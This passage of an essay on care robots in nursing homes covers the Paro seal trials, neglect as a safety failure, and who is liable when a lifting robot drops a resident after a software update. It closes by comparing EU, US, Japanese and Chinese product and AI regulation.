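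Contact matters to workers as well. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, argue that care can be meaningful work, and not only a burden for machines to relieve, because it uses skill and judgement, develops virtues such as empathy, serves a purpose and fits with the worker's values and relationships. They cite research in which workers who became more empathetic were more satisfied and less burnt out. A job spent answering alarms offers few of these sources of meaning. Workers who leave it also take with them their knowledge of how each resident normally behaves, which helps them notice when something is wrong.

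### The seal that was switched off

Losing human contact would be less of a concern if a robot could provide company by itself. Paro is the robot most widely tested for this purpose. Howe and Florek write in Social Europe that studies in Australia, Japan and Denmark found no difference between Paro and a "placebo" such as a similar soft toy. They suggest that residents may just enjoy the novelty.

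In the largest of these trials, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) gave 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes either Paro, the robotic seal, a Paro with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. The sessions with the seals were unguided and lasted 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. On some measures, the working seal also improved mood and agitation compared with usual care, but it did no better than the switched-off seal on either. In Denmark, Karen Thodberg and colleagues (2016) had a visitor bring nursing home residents a dog, a Paro or a toy cat. Residents touched and talked to the dog and the seal more than the toy cat.

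Paro's electronics seem to attract attention, but much of the comfort may come from holding something soft. A home with 400,000 yen to spend on a Paro could try a soft toy first. Neither trial compared Paro with a care worker who sat and talked for the same 15 minutes, so the trials don't support replacing care workers with Paro. Wright's observations also suggest that it would be unwise to leave some residents alone with it.

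### Whether neglect is a safety failure

A resident can come to harm because nobody does something she needs, even if every robot in her room works perfectly. She may develop a pressure ulcer because nobody turned her, and a badly infected ulcer can kill her. Most discussions of robot safety are instead about things a robot does, such as dropping or hitting someone.

This should count as a safety failure partly because the injury is physical, foreseeable and usually preventable. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which analysed surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes from 2020, 2022 and 2024, found that homes with more staff per resident reported fewer ulcers but did not restrain residents any less often. The association with ulcers may not be causal, since well-run homes may both employ more people and prevent more ulcers. But if a home cuts staff and its residents develop more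 ulcers, it would not make sense to call its robots safe just because none of them touched anyone.

One objection to counting neglect as a safety failure is that "safety" could expand to include everything good about care. A home that offers dull activities isn't unsafe, and managers who record boredom alongside broken hips may pay less attention to injuries. A reasonable boundary is to count neglect as a safety failure when it leads to an injury or illness that ordinary care would probably have prevented. Loneliness should be measured separately because, although it can damage health, a home can rarely trace the damage to particular missed conversations.

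Even physical neglect can be hard to recognise. In a trial by another Japanese operator, Charm Care, which the ministry also describes, three homes used more absorbent pads and monitoring devices at night. Staff changed each resident's pads an average of 1.4 times a night instead of 2.2, and had more time to rest. Fewer changes could mean that residents slept better or that they lay in wet beds for hours, so the homes also used a standard score for the risk of pressure ulcers. The score stayed the same or improved for 89.8 per cent of residents. It got worse for the other tenth, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the new routine was responsible. Someone has to check those residents' skin, which staff would have seen during the pad changes that were cut.

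## Who answers for harm, and what the law requires

A resident hurt in a thinly staffed home may have a claim against people who have never been inside the building. Suppose a home for 30 people has one care worker on duty at night. A woman asks to go to the toilet, and a transfer robot begins to lift her from her bed while the worker is answering an alarm in another room. The robot's grip loosens, and the woman falls and breaks her hip.

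The robot's maker had sent it a software update the afternoon before. The update included another company's new vision model, which uses camera images to check whether the robot has a secure hold. The model misidentified a folded blanket as the woman's back.

### What each of them could have known

| | Could have known | Could have prevented the fall by |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | How few people under blankets it had tested the update on | Testing more, updating a few robots first, or adding a grip sensor that doesn't rely on the camera |
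| Model supplier | How often its model misjudges covered bodies | Warning the maker |
| Care home | That new software had arrived and one worker was on duty | Using an ordinary hoist until staff had tried the update by day |
| Worker | Nothing about the update, unless someone told her | Nothing, once the lift had begun |

The maker had the best chance to prevent the harm. Suppose it tested the update in 2,000 lifts and nobody fell. That result would give reasonable confidence only that the robot drops someone less than about once in 670 lifts. If the home's 30 residents each need six lifts a day, a robot with that failure rate would drop someone about every four days.

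How much the model supplier could have done to prevent harm depends on what the robot's maker told it. A company that sells software for recognising people in pictures may not know that a robot relies on the software when physically supporting someone.

The home's written instructions require a worker to stand beside the robot during every lift. If residents need 20 ten-minute transfers a night, the worker will spend 200 minutes of a ten-hour shift beside the robot. About a third of alarms will therefore sound during a transfer, when she must either break the rule or ignore the alarm. The manager who wrote the rule and drew up the rota could have foreseen this conflict.

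But obeying the rule would not have saved this resident, because she hit the floor in under half a second, too fast for anyone to catch her. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. Here it would have, so the worker's absence did not cause the fall. If a strap had been hanging loose before the lift, however, a worker at the bedside could have seen it, and the home's staffing would be one of the causes.

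### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it.
2. Neither the maker nor the user can fully foresee how a learning machine will behave.
3. So when a learning machine does harm, it may be that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

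Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap.

One reply to the claim that no one is responsible is that someone chose to deploy the machine. A man who brings an unpredictable dog into a nursery is responsible if it bites a child, even if he could not have known which child or when. Likewise, the maker of a lifting robot did not need to foresee the particular error to be responsible, because it knew that the model would sometimes be wrong while people were hanging in the air. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) adds that engineering does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide how to share out responsibility when they develop and adopt a technology.

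This reply defeats the argument in the case of the blanket, because the model changed when the maker installed a new version, at a time the maker chose, and not by learning in the woman's bedroom. The reply works less well if everyone was careful. Suppose the maker had tested the robot thoroughly, the robot dropped people far less often than nurses do, and the home had staffed the night properly. Choosing to use the robot would then have been right, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for the one resident it dropped. Matthias may therefore be right that sometimes no one is to blame, but someone can still owe her compensation for her broken hip, because the law can make a company pay without finding it at fault.

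### Why the nearest worker gets the blame

In practice, a care home is more likely to blame the wrong person than to blame no one. The worker is easy to blame because she was on duty, broke a written rule and was the first to find the resident, while an expert may need weeks to find the error in the robot's vision model.

A person with little real control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for harm, which protects the technology and its maker. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article, after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver.

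In the best-known example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. A care worker who was busy in another room when a robot caused harm would have a much better defence than Vasquez, because she was doing her job.

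A care home can protect its workers by recording the circumstances of an accident as well as what the workers did. The accident report should include the robot's software version, the number of people on duty and which other alarms were sounding. Without these details, an investigator will see only that a worker was absent when a rule required her to be there.

### The claim for compensation in Europe

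The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness, but she must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The directive treats software as a product and holds the maker liable for defects introduced by the maker's updates.

The maker's liability may depend heavily on when the home's robot went on the market. Under the 1985 directive, which still covers older products, a maker can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. If the home bought its robot in 2025, the maker may be able to argue this even if a 2027 update caused the harm.

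The woman's family can't inspect a vision model, but if their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use, and a lifting robot dropping someone looks like such a malfunction.

The family can also claim from the model supplier, because the directive covers makers of defective components. The supplier can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the robot's design, for example because the maker relied on a general-purpose model without a second sensor.

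Suppose a court awards the woman €100,000 and considers the home 40 per cent to blame. The maker still owes her the full amount, even though the home also made a mistake, but can then try to recover €40,000 from the home under national law. This rule is good for residents, who would otherwise have to wait while the two companies argued.

A claim against a care home depends on each country's negligence and contract law. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Employers generally have to pay for harm their workers carelessly cause, so the worker is unlikely to owe the family money, though she could still lose her job.

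### What a maker must do before selling the robot

For a lifting robot that isn't a medical device, the main EU law meant to prevent injuries is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) generally requires that a person being lifted by a machine have controls for moving up and down, and that the movement stop when the person lets go of them. Makers can depart from this where safety calls for another solution, as it would for someone with advanced dementia. The regulation also requires makers to keep a record of each version of the safety software for five years, which would help an inspector find out what had changed before a fall.

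Robots that move around by themselves face further requirements. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm machinery association CEMA, explains that such a machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The rule applies "where relevant" and requires the maker to build this function, but it doesn't require the home to have someone free to watch the robot.

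Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state.

However, Article 14 will not apply directly to the lifting robot, because an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules as a whole. The rules for AI in regulated products had been due in August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

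| Date | What happens | What it means for care robots |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect | Article 14 will reach lifting machines only through machinery law |
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability directive takes over | Makers answer for updates to robots sold after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies | Supervisors get alerts and a remote stop |
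| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules start for listed high-risk uses | They cover companion robots that read emotions from faces or voices |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start for AI in medical devices, and the Commission's machinery requirements must apply by then | Requirements like those of Article 14 reach lifting robots |

The rules on human oversight will apply to robots that read a resident's mood eight months before they apply to robots that lift her, although the lifting robots pose a greater risk of physical injury, such as a broken hip. Lawmakers had reasons for this order, since emotion recognition threatens privacy and machinery already has its own safety law.

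EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise makers' duties rather than remove them, and notes that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The Commission must carry over human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other requirements.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that only a handful of articles in the amended Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Two of the articles left out matter to patients. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to put people in charge of it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 25 requires a model supplier to agree in writing to give the maker the information it needs. Without it, a robot maker that wants that information will have to require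 it in its contract with the supplier. Read literally, the amended Act also exempts these systems from its mild duty to support staff in learning about AI. Other EU law requires employers to train workers to use their equipment, but its purpose is to protect the workers rather than patients.

The lifting robot may also fall outside the high-risk category. It is high-risk only if an independent body has to assess it, and the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The vision model was trained before the maker installed it and didn't change until the next update. It is unclear whether that counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the Commission's new requirements might never apply to the software that made the robot drop her.

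Until technical standards for AI in machinery exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers who want to avoid liability to assess risks against the current state of science and technology. In 2027, for example, a maker could hardly argue that the risk of blankets confusing a camera was unknown.

### When a robot becomes a medical device

EU law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes compensating for a disability. How a maker describes a robot can therefore affect which rules apply. The intended purpose can differ even between versions of the same robot. Japan approved one version of Cyberdyne's wearable robot HAL in 2015 as a medical device for people with certain neuromuscular diseases, while care workers wear the lumbar version to protect their own backs.

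Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if an independent assessor (a "notified body") has to approve the device. In RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a lawyer puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. In a table by MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group of medical device regulators, most Class I devices fall below it. Ordinary patient hoists are normally Class I, and their makers certify them themselves.

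| How the maker sells the same robot | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| As a machine for care staff | Through machinery law by August 2028, if the robot is high-risk |
| As a Class I medical device | No |
| As a medical device in Class IIa or above | Directly, from August 2028, together with the home's duties under Article 26 |
| As a household appliance | Probably not |

The second row shows a serious weakness. A maker who calls the robot a kind of hoist could escape the oversight rules by declaring a medical purpose. The robot would still have to meet the rules for medical devices and any more specific machinery requirements, such as those on lifting people, but nobody outside the company would have to check the AI before the robot held someone.

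Some household robots may fall outside the EU's Machinery Regulation. The 2021 proposal for the regulation, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, excluded household appliances covered by other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment, and the final regulation kept this exclusion. The exclusion does not extend to electrically operated furniture. A bed that turns into a wheelchair could therefore count as machinery in someone's home even if a robot that fetches medicine there did not.

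Even robots above the threshold may avoid the new rules for years. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a robot model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the vision model that determines whether the robot lets go of someone should surely count as a significant change, but the maker has an incentive to call it routine.

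Device makers consider the present rules too strict. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe regrets that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. The Commission had proposed moving medical devices to the same part of the annex as machinery, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), but the July amendment left them where they were. Two sets of paperwork are a real burden for a small company. But the existing arrangement has a clear advantage for care homes, because only it also requires a home to put a trained person with authority in charge.

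### Three American routes, and a way round them

In the United States, the FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's structure or function. Three routes matter most for care robots.

FDA *clearance* requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA exempts ordinary patient lifts from this requirement. The exemption doesn't cover lifts that use a fundamentally different technology, which probably include a robot that decides for itself how to hold someone.

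*De Novo classification* is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA creates a category for the device and sets conditions that later products must also meet. It did this in 2014 for the ReWalk, a powered exoskeleton. Makers of such exoskeletons must provide training that teaches the user, the clinician and a companion to use all the safety features. A similar condition for transfer robots would ensure that at least one person nearby knew how to step in.

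A *research exemption* lets a team test an unapproved device on people. If the risk is significant, both the FDA and an ethics committee must approve the study first. The telesurgery between two Florida hospitals took place under such an exemption.

The FDA also handles updates sensibly. A maker can submit a plan that describes which changes it will make to its AI and how it will test each one. It can then install those updates without a new application. It has to apply again for other changes that could significantly affect safety. The family's lawyer would want to know whether the plan included the new vision model.

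None of this applies to a home robot sold without medical claims. A robot that carries laundry, fetches water and chats is a consumer product, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve before sale. But leaving the word "medical" out of an advertisement doesn't always exempt a robot, since the FDA can also infer its purpose from its design and how its maker sells it. A patient sling, for example, would be strong evidence that a robot was meant to lift patients.

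The difference also affects how soon makers learn of accidents. An American nursing home must report a serious injury to the maker within ten working days if the robot is a medical device, but has no such duty if it is a consumer product. The maker of a consumer robot may therefore take longer to discover that the same update is loosening grips elsewhere.

The woman's claim for compensation would depend mainly on state law. FDA clearance usually doesn't protect a maker from such claims, but full approval, which the FDA requires for the riskiest devices, often does. Nursing homes that take federal money must also provide "adequate supervision" to prevent accidents. An inspector could apply that rule to a home with one worker at night, even though the rule doesn't specify a number of workers or minutes.

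### Japan and China

Japan has promoted care robots more than almost any other country, but does little to regulate the ones without a medical purpose. Makers can seek a certificate under the ISO standard for care robots, as Panasonic did for its Resyone bed in 2014, but this is voluntary. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and has no penalties.

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. It covers physical products and applies mainly to their condition at delivery. A robot delivered with faulty software is covered, but a faulty update installed two years later may not be. If such an update led to a resident's injury, the family might have to prove that the maker was negligent, which is hard without access to the maker's tests. A claim against the care home would be easier, because the home has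 a contract to look after the resident safely. Care homes must also report accidents to the municipality.

China's Civil Code suits the case better. An injured person can claim from either the maker or the seller, and a maker that discovers a defect after sale must warn people, stop selling the product or recall it. If the maker had already heard of a loosened grip in another home and done nothing, it would owe compensation for the further harm. The employer pays for a worker's mistakes but can recover money from her if she was grossly negligent, so breaking a written rule could leave her owing a large sum. As in Japan, the strictest checks before sale apply to medical devices. In June 2025 two Chinese ministries launched a pilot programme for care robots in homes and institutions, which could produce accident figures that no country yet has.

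### Which conditions of control the law demands

The next table compares these rules with the five things a person needs to prevent harm: information, time, skill, authority and means. It omits ordinary instructions and warnings, which makers must supply almost everywhere.

| Rules | Conditions they demand | Conditions they leave to the care home |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Information and means, for robots that move around by themselves | Time, skill, authority |
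| EU AI Act, where it applies directly | Information, skill, authority, means | Time |
| US rules for medical devices | Means, and skill where the FDA requires training | Time, authority, often information |
| US rules for consumer robots | None before sale | All five |
| Japanese and Chinese rules for non-medical robots | Few or none before sale | Nearly all |

The table omits liability law because it does not directly require any of the conditions. But a maker that has to pay for every broken hip has a reason to test its updates with blankets, so liability law may help this resident more than the rules in the table do.

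None of the product rules in the table specifies how quickly somebody must be able to reach the resident. A regulator of machines can't easily set a time limit, because the time depends on the length of the corridor and the number of people on duty. Without such a limit, a maker can supply a perfect alarm and stop button and comply fully with the rules, even when the only person who could use them is helping someone else.

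Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that a care robot, its model, the cloud service and the care platform may all come from different companies. He also concludes that the institution that deploys the system should stay accountable for the whole service. This makes sense for a care home resident, who chose the home and has probably never heard of the model supplier. It is fair to the home only if the home can get the facts and pass on the cost of others' mistakes.

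Marciniak recommends that public buyers use contracts that guarantee access to logs, independent audits and a way to change suppliers. A care home could add a clause allowing the maker to install updates only on weekday mornings, so that two workers can test the robot with a weighted dummy under a blanket before it lifts anyone.
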